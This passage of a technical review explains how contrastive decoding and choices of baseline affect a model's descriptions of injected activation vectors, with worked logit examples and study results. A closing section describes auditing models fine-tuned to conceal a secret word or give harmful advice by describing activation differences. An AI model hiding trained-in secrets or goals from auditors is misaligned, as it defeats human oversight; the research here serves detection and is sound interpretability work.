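The best size varies between vectors, so the experimenters looked for ways to choose it automatically. They tried the cosine similarity between the direction and a later activation at the end of the prompt, but this kept rising after the definitions had become empty. They also tried the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer, which often dipped near a good size. Using both measures to pick three definitions per direction left far less to read than keeping all 32, and agreement with existing labels was slightly higher, at about 54 per cent compared with 51 per cent.

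The wording of the request also mattered. One direction responded to words beginning with "Char". When the experimenters asked the model for the direction's meaning, it gave definitions like "a give or gift", perhaps from "charity". When they asked it to repeat "X" four times, it sometimes produced the right letters. It was also easier to spot when this second request failed, because the model usually wrote a blank or the word "repeat".

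Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, measured how much resizing can achieve. They kept the model frozen and trained a small adapter to transform each vector h before injection:

f(h) = s·h + b

Here s is a single number and b is a vector that stays the same for every h. On autoencoder directions with known labels, learning s alone reduced the loss from 4.83 to 4.54. Learning b as well reduced it to 1.79, and much larger adapters reached only about 1.62. Because b is constant, it can't carry information about any particular vector, so part of the improvement may come from getting the model to write in the style of the labels.

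The adapter also made the descriptions more accurate. On recorded vectors for Wikipedia topics, its descriptions identified the right topic 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for plain injection, with six sizes tried in each case. The vectors did contain the topics, so a generic answer to a plain request is weak evidence that a vector is empty.

A large vector can also change the model's behaviour while it is writing the description. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* asked Phi-3 Mini to explain a vector that makes the model refuse requests. Some answers were apt, including "refusing to deal with a situation". When the vector was large, the model refused to answer, which reveals what the vector does but is useless as a description.

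The same experimenters had less success with MELBO vectors. One such vector made Phi-3 begin its answers to a multiplication problem with an asterisk. They approximated its effect in a later layer with two autoencoder directions and asked the model to describe each, but neither description mentioned the asterisk. The model described one direction as "calculate", and adding that direction did turn instructions into arithmetic problems. For the other direction it often wrote "no", and adding it made the model output "NO" and then break down.

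## The contrastive rule, step by step

Contrastive decoding began as a way to improve a language model's prose. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran a large model alongside a small one from the same family. Large models sometimes repeat themselves or wander off the subject, and small models do so more often. The researchers therefore scored each possible next token by how much more likely it was in the large model:

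score(w) = log p_large(w) − log p_small(w)

In one of their examples, the large model assigned high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which had already appeared in the text, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". After the subtraction, "1961" scored well above both.

A difference of logarithms does not depend on how likely a token is in absolute terms. In the same example, "NetMessage" had the highest score, 10.6, even though its probability was only about 3 in a billion in the large model and 8 in 100 trillion in the small one. To fix this, the researchers used the plausibility cutoff, which discards any token whose probability in the large model is below a set share of the top token's, in their case 0.1. Human judges comparing texts for coherence preferred the contrastive ones 2.6 times as often as those from nucleus sampling, a standard method.

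Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, replaced the two models with two runs of a single model, one with a document in its prompt and one without. The contrast helped most when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. Reading a vector is a similar problem, because the vector also has to compete with what the model would say anyway. With a vector in place of the document, the rule is

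score(w) = (1 + α) · a(w) − α · b(w)

where a(w) is the logit of token w with the vector, b(w) is its logit in the baseline pass and α is the contrast strength. A survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Tokens*, gives the equivalent form a(w) + α(a(w) − b(w)), which is easier to interpret. It starts from the ordinary logit and adds a bonus for whatever the vector raised. At α = 0 there is no bonus and the model writes as usual. At very large α the bonus swamps the ordinary logit, which leaves the plain difference that Li, Holtzman and colleagues used.

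The same arithmetic has many names. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) traces it through work on toxic language, image generation and reasoning. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) uses a single weight γ, equal to 1 + α, so a γ of 1 means no contrast. Brzozowski and colleagues use β for the strength and α for the cutoff, as do O'Brien and Lewis (2023) in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Anyone comparing their settings with those here has to swap the two letters.

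### Two passes, one text

For an injected vector, the procedure goes like this:

1. Set up the request for a description twice, once with the vector and once without it.
2. Run both passes to get the logits a(w) and b(w) for every possible next token.
3. Find the most likely token in the pass with the vector, and discard every token that has less than β times its probability.
4. Compute (1 + α)a(w) − αb(w) for the tokens that remain.
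5. Pick the token with the highest score, or turn the scores into probabilities with softmax and draw a token at random.
6. Add that token to the text in both passes and return to step 2, until the description ends.

Step 6 keeps the two passes comparable. If each pass generated its own text, the texts would soon diverge, and subtracting one set of logits from the other would be meaningless.

Two passes take up to twice as much compute as one, but some of the work overlaps because the passes are identical up to the layer where the vector enters. *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) uses a similar overlap in models that take images as input. Its two branches split only in the later layers, which avoids a full second pass.

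### Probability multiplied by a likelihood ratio

After softmax, the contrastive probability of a token is proportional to

exp(a(w) + α(a(w) − b(w))) = exp(a(w)) · [exp(a(w)) / exp(b(w))]^α

Let p_v(w) be the token's ordinary probability with the vector and p₀(w) its probability in the baseline pass. Then exp(a(w)) is p_v(w) times a total that is the same for every token, and exp(b(w)) is p₀(w) times another such total. Both totals cancel in the softmax, which leaves

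p_c(w) ∝ p_v(w) · [p_v(w) / p₀(w)]^α

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, the usual statistical measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. If the vector was equally likely to be present or absent before we saw the word, a ratio of 5 makes the odds 5 to 1 that it was present. Contrastive decoding therefore looks for words that are reasonably likely when the vector is present and are also evidence of its presence, and α sets how much weight that evidence gets.

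A token can have a very high likelihood ratio without describing what the vector means. For example, a stray symbol might appear only when the vector is present. The cutoff removes most such tokens, but it does not follow from the derivation above. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), which adds the cutoff to classifier-free guidance, acknowledges that this departs from the probabilistic interpretation but justifies it by its good results in practice.

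### A worked example

Suppose a vector is about cats, and the model must next write the main word of the vector's description. The table gives invented logits for three tokens, followed by their contrastive scores at three strengths.

| Token | Logit with the vector | Logit without it | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "helpful" | 3.0 | 3.0 | **3.0** | 3.0 | 3.0 |
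| "feline" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | **4.5** | 8.5 |
| junk token | −4.0 | −9.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 | **11.0** |

With no contrast, "helpful" scores highest, although the vector did not change its logit. "Feline" gains 2 points for each unit of α and takes the lead at α = 0.25. The junk token gains 5 points per unit, so it overtakes "feline" at about α = 2.17. The rule gives the right word only between those two values. Someone with an unknown vector cannot know where this range lies, or whether it exists.

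A cutoff of β = 0.1 fixes the problem at large α. With the vector, the three tokens have probabilities of 62.2, 37.7 and 0.06 per cent, so a token needs at least 6.2 per cent, a tenth of the highest, to remain a candidate. This excludes the junk token at every α, and "feline" scores highest at α = 3.

Junk tokens cause trouble at even lower values of α if the model samples its tokens at random. At α = 1 the junk token has a 2.4 per cent chance of appearing, about 40 times its chance without the contrast. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. If 100 of them had the junk token's logits, the chance of drawing one of them would be 71 per cent at α = 1, compared with 5 per cent at α = 0.

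But the cutoff can remove good words too. It discards every token whose logit is more than 2.3 below the top token's, because log 0.1 is about −2.3. If the vector had raised "feline" only to 0.6, the word would be discarded whatever the value of α. With this cutoff, the contrast can promote only words that the vector has already made at least a tenth as likely as the top token.

### Strength and cutoff in practice

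Brzozowski and colleagues measured this trade-off on a related problem. They took models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on documents full of false facts, and ran each one alongside the original model. The contrast between the two models wrote text from openings as vague as "The" or "It". A language model summarised 50 such texts, and a separate grader gave the summary between 1 and 5 points for the specific facts it contained. These are some of the average scores, with the letters swapped to match the rule above:

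| Model | α | No cutoff | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.89 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 3.13 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 3.96 | 3.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 1.24 |

For the small Gemma model, a strong contrast without a cutoff did slightly worse than no contrast, and a cutoff of 0.1 gave the best result. The larger Qwen model did best with no cutoff, reaching 4.36 at α = 2. A cutoff of 0.5 wiped out nearly everything. According to the researchers, the larger model spreads its probability over more words, so the words it learned in fine-tuning fell below the cutoff.

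At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the contrast beat another method on 19 of 20 combinations of model and facts. That method steers the model with recorded differences in activations and usually recovered only the general subject. The size of the contrast's own contribution is less clear. At β = 0.1, it raised Qwen's score from 1.82 to 3.49, but the cutoff had caused much of the low starting score. With no cutoff, the contrast at the same strength raised the score from 3.13 to 3.96.

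This was also easier than describing a vector, because the fine-tuned model could write more text like its training documents, whereas a model with an injected vector has to talk about the vector.

### Words that follow from earlier words

Both passes receive the same text, including the description so far, so the baseline's predictions also depend on the words already chosen. Once the rule has picked "feline", a model without the vector can continue writing about cats. The description may then mention companionship and purring because those ideas follow from "feline" in ordinary English, and a reader might mistake one finding about the vector for three.

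A word-by-word log-ratio can expose this. For each word in the finished description, it is

r(w) = log p_v(w | earlier words) − log p₀(w | earlier words)

which is close to zero if the word was about as likely without the vector. Here is an invented continuation of the example:

| Word | Probability with the vector | Probability without it | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| feline | 0.377 | 0.076 | 1.60 |
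| companion | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| that | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| purrs | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| softly | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.09 |

The log-ratios of the words add up to the log-ratio of the whole phrase, which is 1.60. The word "feline" alone has the same log-ratio, so the four later words add no evidence that the vector was present.

The calculation must use probabilities rather than raw logits. "Helpful" had a logit of 3.0 in both passes, but its probability fell from 0.92 to 0.62 when the vector raised the logit of "feline", so its log-ratio is −0.40.

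Li, Holtzman and colleagues found a real example within a single word. Their models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both the large and the small model gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the log-ratio was only 0.0006. This was a problem for them because bad continuations scored higher. The cutoff fixed it by leaving "orn" as the only candidate. The tiny ratio is useful to someone reading a vector, since it shows that "orn" is there because of "unic".

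However, a low log-ratio doesn't prove that the vector is unrelated to a word. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a soft prompt that made Gemma 3 4B answer in Spanish. Asked what the soft prompt meant, the model always answered in Spanish, starting with phrases like "La instrucción al principio de tu mensaje". The experiment didn't use contrastive decoding. If it had, the opening "La" would probably have had a high log-ratio, because a baseline pass would have started in English. After that, both passes would have been continuing a Spanish sentence, so the ratios would have dropped, even though the soft prompt was meant to produce Spanish.

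High log-ratios need some caution too, because the rule selects for them. Tokens drawn with the vector have an average log-ratio of zero or more whatever the vector is, and increasing α raises that average. Even a random vector would produce a description with some high values. The log-ratios show where the vector affected the text, but a word can appear because of the vector and still describe it badly.

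### Contrast as extrapolation

The original argument for contrastive decoding was that it subtracts bad habits. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a more exact account. If a token's logit is higher in a large model than in a small one, it would probably be higher still in an even larger model. They assume that logits change in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, and they divide the small model's logits by a temperature T greater than 1. Under those conditions, they prove that the contrastive scores are those of a hypothetical model, apart from a constant factor. Its size is

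(large size^T / small size)^(1/(T − 1))

For models with 13 billion and 125 million parameters and T = 2, that comes to about 1.35 trillion.

The same reasoning applies to the length of a vector. Suppose that adding the vector moves a logit from b to a, and that the logit responds in a straight line. A vector 1 + α times as long would then move it to

b + (1 + α)(a − b) = (1 + α)a − αb

which is the contrastive score. A contrast with α = 1 therefore imitates doubling the vector. In the worked example, doubling would take "feline" from 0.5 up by twice 2.0, to 4.5, as in the table.

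This makes contrastive decoding closely related to Superscopes, but Superscopes multiplies the vector itself, while the contrast exaggerates the final scores and leaves the activations unchanged. That may avoid some of the nonsense and refusals that oversized vectors cause. The straight-line assumption is doubtful for MELBO vectors, which are long enough that later layers no longer respond in proportion. For those vectors, the contrastive scores may not match what the model would produce with the vector at any length.

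### Where the contrast fails

Extrapolation can lead to what Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a simple question point to bees. The small and large models both produce that answer, but only the large one also has "Invertebrates" as a candidate. The contrast then ranks "Invertebrates" first, even though the answer must be able to fly and many invertebrates can't.

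This happens because no probability can exceed 1, so a word's baseline probability limits its likelihood ratio. A word with a baseline probability of 0.9 can have a ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, while a word at 0.001 can have a ratio of up to 1,000. If an optimiser had found the equivalent of "You are a helpful assistant", that sentence would be the right description, but the contrast could do little to raise it above more unusual wording. According to Chang and colleagues, a cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and a very strict cutoff leaves the text with little variety.

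The contrast can also promote a plausible wrong word. *CONCOR* (2026) sets up the comparison for models that describe images, where the baseline pass receives a different version of the visual input. Translated to vectors, the lead of a right word R over a wrong word W is

(a_R − a_W) + α[(a_R − b_R) − (a_W − b_W)]

so the contrast helps only if the vector raises the right word more than the wrong one. Imagine that the cat vector raises "feline" from 0.5 to 2.5, as before, but also raises "canine" from −0.3 to 2.2, because it partly encodes pets in general. Without a contrast "feline" is ahead by 0.3. At α = 1 "canine" leads by 4.7 to 4.5, and the cutoff is no help because both words are plausible.

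Something similar happens with images. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examines yes-or-no questions about pictures and identifies a group of false "Yes" answers that the contrast pushes further towards "Yes". It also accepts an earlier critique that the gains reported for contrastive decoding on POPE, a popular test of this kind, are unreliable.

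When the two passes hardly differ, the subtraction mostly amplifies noise. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) tried a contrast in speech recognition, subtracting the scores for partly masked audio from the scores for the full recording. Every α above zero made the transcripts worse. The model had been trained to give the same output for both, so the masked run made the same predictions with some noise added. An optimised vector that barely affects the description would cause a similar problem. Suppose the vector happens to raise one word's score by 0.3 more than another's. At α = 1 that difference would rarely matter, but at α = 10 it adds 3 to the gap between the two scores, which is often enough to decide which word appears.

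Contrastive decoding can exaggerate a real feature of the training data. In experiments by Brzozowski and colleagues, the contrastive texts repeatedly mentioned Dr Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert in fields from drug approval to Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her as a character, so the contrast revealed something nobody had planted on purpose. For four of the five subjects, she appeared in 25 to 56 per cent of the documents and 14 to 48 per cent of the contrastive texts. For cake baking, however, she appeared in 0.5 per cent of the documents and 49 per cent of the texts. Someone who saw only the texts would have thought she was a central figure in the baking data.

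### Evidence from optimised vectors

No study appears to have applied the contrastive rule directly to an optimised vector, so the evidence comes from separate work on the rule and on optimised vectors. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to injected vectors in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, but they had recorded those vectors from known texts. A forum post, *Preregistration*, sets out a plan for a related tool that would use learned weights to combine the scores from several ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues and Ramati and colleagues worked with optimised vectors but used no contrast.

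*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* belongs with the second group, and its results suggest a limit on what a contrast could add. The experimenters trained four vectors to imitate the instruction "Be concise". In their usual position before the user's message, the vectors closed 97 per cent of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and its behaviour with the real instruction, but the model's descriptions of them included "Rewrite." and "Continue the text". New vectors trained inside short phrases such as "Be ___" and "Act ___" closed 99 per cent of the gap, and the model described them as "Be concise."

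The two sets of vectors had almost the same effect on behaviour, so the better description probably came from the form of the vectors. A contrast might have removed "Rewrite." from the earlier descriptions, if the model tended to write that anyway. It could have produced "concise" only if the vectors had already made the word likely enough to pass the cutoff.

In another test, the experimenters trained vectors to imitate a steering vector that made the model write like a brooding literary narrator. The descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which is apt, and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't exist. A contrast could well make such inventions more common, because a baseline pass would give the opening letters of "Iaeb" almost no probability, making their likelihood ratio very high. The name might well survive the cutoff too, since the model had already written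 it without any contrast.

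## Choosing the baseline

So far, the baseline pass has been the same request for a description, run without the vector. Researchers can also subtract a different baseline, which can change the description of the same vector.

Take the cat vector from the worked example, with which the model gave "helpful" a logit of 3.0 and "feline" a logit of 2.5. Suppose a researcher trains a control vector on data from models that love other animals and uses it in the baseline pass. The control vector encourages talk of pets in general, so the baseline logits are now 1.0 for "helpful" and 2.5 for "feline". At α = 1 the scores are:

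| Token | Logit with the cat vector | Baseline logit, no vector | Score | Baseline logit, control vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "helpful" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | **5.0** |
| "feline" | 2.5 | 0.5 | **4.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The same vector now has two descriptions. With the control vector as the baseline, "helpful" leads by 0.5 + 2α, so changing α won't return "feline" to first place. "Helpful" is also misleading on its own. The cat vector leaves that word's logit at 3.0, the same as with no vector, and the score reaches 5.0 only because the control vector lowers the logit.

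*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) takes a principle from the philosophy of explanation: when we explain why one thing happened instead of another, the alternative we choose determines the answer. Tuomi recorded activations from Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, as it read "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", subtracted one from the other and projected the difference onto the vocabulary. Subtracting cold from hot gave food words such as "crispy" and "delicious", while the reverse gave "grooming" and "breeds".

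### True content that the baseline shares

A baseline can remove part of a correct description. Suppose the cat vector carries "loves cats" and the control vector comes from a model that loves dogs. If "loves" has a probability of 0.4 with either vector, its likelihood ratio is 1. If "cats" has a probability of 0.3 with the cat vector and 0.01 with the control, its ratio is 30. At α = 1, the contrast multiplies the weight of "cats" by 30 and leaves the weight of "loves" unchanged. The description will probably mention cats but may not mention love, so a reader couldn't tell whether the vector carries affection for cats or dislike of them.

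*PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a prompt for a wanted behaviour with a prompt for its opposite. This makes common, uninformative words less likely, which the paper presents as an advantage. However, *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that where the two passes already agree, too much contrast disrupts text that was fine without it.

Using several baselines helps only partly. To isolate the fact that a hot dog is edible, Tuomi suggests contrasting it with an angry dog, a small dog and a pet dog, then averaging the differences. Anger, size and tameness vary between the baselines and mostly cancel, while edibility remains. Similarly, averaging over control vectors for dogs, owls and eagles would weaken anything peculiar to one of them, but would still remove the love of animals that they all share with the cat vector.

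### The main candidates

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of ways to reduce false statements, stresses that a contrastive method's behaviour depends on what differs between its two passes. For a description of a vector, the main options are:

| Baseline | What it subtracts | What it leaves | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, no vector | The usual answer to the request, including any talk about the placeholder | Everything the vector changes, including errors it causes | A first look at an unknown vector |
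| Zero vector | The usual answer when the slot is blank | The vector's effect, plus any oddities of a blank slot | Vectors that replace an activation |
| Average activation | What ordinary text has in common at that position | What is unusual about the vector | Vectors similar in length to ordinary activations |
| Random vector of equal length | The disruption that any vector of that size causes | The effect of this particular direction | Long vectors that damage the text |
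| The vector before training | The effect of the starting point and of the extra positions | What training changed | Soft prompts |
| Vector trained on control data | What training on any similar data produces | What is peculiar to this dataset | Comparing datasets |
| Default system prompt | The standard assistant's manner | Departures from it | Soft prompts in the system prompt's place |
| Model before fine-tuning | What the model knew and did already | What fine-tuning changed | Vectors that come from fine-tuning or imitate it |

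No study appears to have tested a zero vector, an untrained vector or a control vector as a baseline for describing vectors, so the rows for those three options are based on reasoning about how the passes would differ.

Whether a zero vector differs from no vector depends on how the vector enters the model. If a researcher adds the vector to an activation, adding zeros changes nothing, so the two baselines are identical. If the vector replaces the activation at the "x" in a description prompt, removing it restores the activation for "x", while a zero vector leaves all zeros there. Restoring the "x" is useful when the model describes the placeholder instead of the vector, as Vicuna did when it described the x instead of Paris Hilton. Both passes would then favour words about the placeholder, and the contrast would lower their scores. Using zeros avoids subtracting the meaning of "x", but ordinary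 text never produces an all-zero activation, so the baseline logits may be odd for reasons unrelated to the vector.

Using an average activation as the baseline keeps the slot closer to normal. In one test, Tuomi read "My grandmother said that the hot dog was" against the average of 100 English sentences of the same length. The top words were "not", "made" and "always" at layer 20, and "delicious", "cooked" and "hotter" by layer 28. The contrast with "cold dog" had given food words from layer 8, so the average is a less precise baseline. The average also has to come from comparable text at the same position. The first token in a prompt often has a much larger activation than other tokens, with a length of 941 at layer 8 compared with about 45, and a few of these would dominate any average that included them.

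Tuomi used these averages to produce lists of words, not to generate descriptions. For generation, the text in the two passes should also match as closely as possible. When Tuomi changed only the first word of one prompt from "The" to "the", the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 dropped from fourth to thirteenth. The activations at that layer reflected the capital letter as well as the food.

Random vectors have the opposite problem, since they may do too little. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needed a neutral direction to compare with one that fine-tuning had produced. They argue that a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions may be one that later layers almost ignore. They instead ran the model on chat data, picked two token positions at random and subtracted one activation from the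 other. The result should lie among the directions that the model uses. Rescaled to the length of an optimised vector, such a difference would probably be a better baseline than pure noise. (Random vectors are also useful for testing whether a description depends on the vector at all, which is a separate matter.)

For a soft prompt, the baseline can be the starting vectors, which occupy the same number of positions. The soft prompts for detecting objects started as the embedding of a space, and the model still described them as a space after training. Contrasting with the starting vectors would suppress that description. But starting vectors made of noise can be a poor baseline. Suppose 128 noise vectors disrupt the model's output so badly that "You are a helpful assistant" has a probability of only 0.05, and training brings it back to 0.4. The sentence's likelihood ratio is then 8, so the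 contrast promotes it instead of suppressing it.

### Default and negative system prompts

A default system prompt avoids this, because the model writes normally in both passes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this baseline in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, where they steered with written instructions instead of vectors. They ran the model once with the instruction they wanted it to follow and once with a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", then applied the same contrastive rule.

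In one of their tests, the instruction confined the assistant to a single subject, such as medicine, and the model had to refuse questions about anything else. The researchers also tried a negative prompt as the baseline. It described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question whatever its role. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Baseline | Relevant questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
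|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Default prompt (α = 2) | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Negative prompt (α = 2) | 97.1 | 55.3 | 3.5 |

With the default prompt, the contrast amplified everything the instruction added, apparently including a general tendency to refuse. With the negative prompt, results on relevant questions barely changed, but the model refused far fewer of the others. Dong and colleagues say the negative prompt's advantage is particularly clear on the disguised questions, but this model did much worse on them with that prompt.

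Their results also show that contrasting two passes that agree can make a model less accurate. When they told Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate a student who is bad at maths, it still answered 91 per cent of the problems correctly. Contrastive decoding at α = 2 lowered this to 11 per cent, as intended. When they told it to imitate a good student, which is much closer to its normal behaviour, the same contrast lowered its score from 92.5 to 75.5 per cent.

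A default baseline would probably work well for a soft prompt trained on a cat lover's number sequences. It would lower the score of "helpful assistant" and leave references to cats in the explanation, although both may be true of the vector. A negative prompt would be harder to write, because the writer has to know what the vector is supposed to be the opposite of.

### The purple broccoli

Gong and colleagues designed their baseline to correct for a model's tendency to answer from general knowledge about the thing the vector represents. They gave a model the sentence "Here is a purple broccoli", recorded the activation at "broccoli" and injected it into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" The model answered "green". Their method, BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration), published in January 2026, runs a baseline pass on "The color of broccoli is green or purple?"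 with nothing injected, so the answer comes from what the model learned about broccoli in training. With this baseline subtracted, the model answered "purple".

To find out how common the problem is, Gong and colleagues collected 1,146 everyday objects and the two colours that most often appear with each in a large sample of web text. They asked each of four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B) to choose between the two colours, in both orders. If a model chose the more common colour both times, the object went into that model's biased set. These sets held between 166 and 516 objects. They then recorded a vector from a sentence that gave the object its less common colour. They used smaller datasets to do the same for gender (106 items, such as jobs and personality traits), culture (62 names, with a birthplace or religion) and age (45 jobs).

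Ordinary Patchscopes was less faithful on the biased objects than on the others, by 18.84 per cent on average (range 11.84 to 28.47). The researchers attribute this to how often each colour appears with the object in training text, but their statistics support only a modest link. The gap in frequency predicted whether an object was biased with a score of 0.58 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

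BALOR greatly improved results on the colour task. The table shows the percentage of times each method named the colour in the source sentence. In the open question, the prompt listed a few other objects with their less common colours and left the colour of x blank.

| Model | Two options, Patchscopes | Two options, BALOR | Open question, Patchscopes | Open question, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
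| Llama 2 7B | 37.1 | 49.4 | 5.4 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1 | 71.7 | 14.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4 | 56.4 | 11.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2 | 73.5 | 18.4 | 68.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of up to 33 per cent. This figure matches the result for Llama 3 8B with two options, but that gain is 33 percentage points, from 23.4 to 56.4 per cent, not a relative improvement of 33 per cent. Some gains on other tasks were larger. On gender, the same model rose from 0 to 54.4 per cent.

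These figures are for a version of BALOR that adds each chosen word to both passes. In another version, the baseline pass continues with its own words. That version lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score on the two-option colour task from 71.7 to 48.8 per cent, but it did better on the age task for all but one of the models. Gong and colleagues recommend using the same text in both passes because it was more stable across settings.

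The main test offers the model two named answers, which makes the scores hard to interpret. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent without using the vector. Llama 2 did no better than this, at 49.4 per cent, and Llama 3 8B did only a little better, at 56.4 per cent. Patchscopes scored lower because the model was biased towards the wrong answer, so part of the gain over Patchscopes may come from removing that bias rather than from reading the colour.

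The correct answer was also always the one the model disfavoured without the vector. Suppose a vector carries no colour at all, leaving the model almost undecided, with logits of 1.0 for "green" and 0.9 for "purple". The question about real broccoli might give 3.0 and 0.0. At α = 1 the contrastive scores are

green: 2 × 1.0 − 3.0 = −1.0

purple: 2 × 0.9 − 0.0 = 1.8

and the method answers "purple". Gong and colleagues did not test vectors from sentences that left the colour out or gave the usual one, so the size of this effect is unknown.

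The open-ended question is better evidence, because lowering the probability of "green" doesn't in itself lead the model to "purple" instead of white or brown. BALOR still named the right colour about half the time or more. On open-ended questions about gender, however, it scored 37.7 per cent for Llama 2, while telling the model to use only evidence from the input scored 82.1 per cent.

BALOR also chooses the layer at which to inject the vector, and the published experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from this choice and how much from the contrast. It scores each layer on two measures: how strongly the activation there, projected onto the vocabulary, favours the stated colour over the usual one, and how closely a change that would make the right answer more likely aligns with a direction for that colour, found by training a classifier. The paper does not say which layer the ordinary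 Patchscopes runs used. If they used the same layer, the contrast accounts for the whole gain. A run at the chosen layer with α = 0 would separate the two effects.

Neither part of the method transfers easily to optimised vectors. Both layer measures require the right answer, which is what someone with an unknown vector is trying to find. The baseline requires the source word, and an optimised vector doesn't have one. Leaving the "x" in the baseline prompt wouldn't solve this. If the vector represents broccoli, the layers after the injection can add "green" by association. A baseline pass with only an "x" wouldn't trigger that association, so subtracting it wouldn't remove "green".

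One could add a word from an initial description, such as "Tokyo", to the baseline prompt for a second attempt. This would subtract what the model usually generates about Tokyo and leave anything else the vector encodes. But if the first description were wrong, the second attempt would subtract the model's usual output about the wrong topic.

### Subtracting vectors instead of logits

A researcher can also subtract the baseline before decoding. Let v be the vector and u a baseline vector, such as an average activation. Contrastive decoding runs one pass with v and another with u, then subtracts the second pass's logits from the first's at every word. The researcher can instead compute v − u once, inject the result and have the model describe it in a single pass, which takes about half the compute.

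If the logits responded to the injected vector in a straight line, the two methods would be closely related. Write o for the logits with a zero vector in the slot and J for the rates at which the logits respond. Then a = o + Jv and b = o + Ju, and the contrastive score is

a + α(a − b) = o + J[v + α(v − u)]

so the contrast would have the same effect as injecting v + α(v − u). Injecting v − u gives o + J(v − u). In both cases o, the model's usual answer, is still there. Contrastive decoding can swamp it by raising α, and using only the difference a − b removes it completely. Subtracting vectors removes what v and u have in common but does nothing about o.

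Subtracting the baseline u from the vector v before projecting onto the vocabulary gives the same result as subtracting their projections afterwards, as long as one leaves out the rescaling step before the final matrix. The order does matter for a model's layers, because they are nonlinear. Suppose a layer outputs zero for any input below 1 and the excess above 1 otherwise. For v = 3 and u = 2, the outputs are 2 and 1, which differ by 1. If we subtract first, the input is v − u = 1 and the output is 0.

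Subtraction also produces an unusual vector, because it removes the component that all of a model's activations share. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can still describe such a vector. It uses four natural language autoencoders, all trained on ordinary activations rather than differences. Each is a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

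The first test used sums such as Greece + Baghdad − Athens, which should give Iraq. Across about 30,000 combinations, the descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time when the activations came from the words themselves, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. This could have been simple association, since a description of Baghdad might mention Iraq. But even when descriptions of the word in Baghdad's position alone never mentioned the answer, descriptions of the combined vector did so 77 to 82 per cent of the time. When the activations came from tokens after the word, the smaller models did worse and relied more on association.

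Blasi Núñez and colleagues then tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on prompts unrelated to the secret. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models, often from positions before the start of the user's message. But "book" and "song" came up whatever the secret was. With Qwen2.5, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the results for models hiding a different word. Subtracting activations did not remove this bias because it comes from the model that writes the descriptions, as does o in the formula above.

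Another problem arose with models that had learned to give harmful advice. Their descriptions usually opened with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. An AI agent that used the descriptions to work out what each model had learned scored 2.67 out of 5 on average. It scored 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, the method of Minder and colleagues, and 1.80 with neither, even though it could question the models directly.

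After further training on differences, the autoencoder for Qwen2.5 named unfamiliar secret words 36 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent. The one for Gemma 3 12B improved only from 6 to 10 per cent. The training also replaced Qwen's tendency to mention "leaf" with a tendency to mention "snow".

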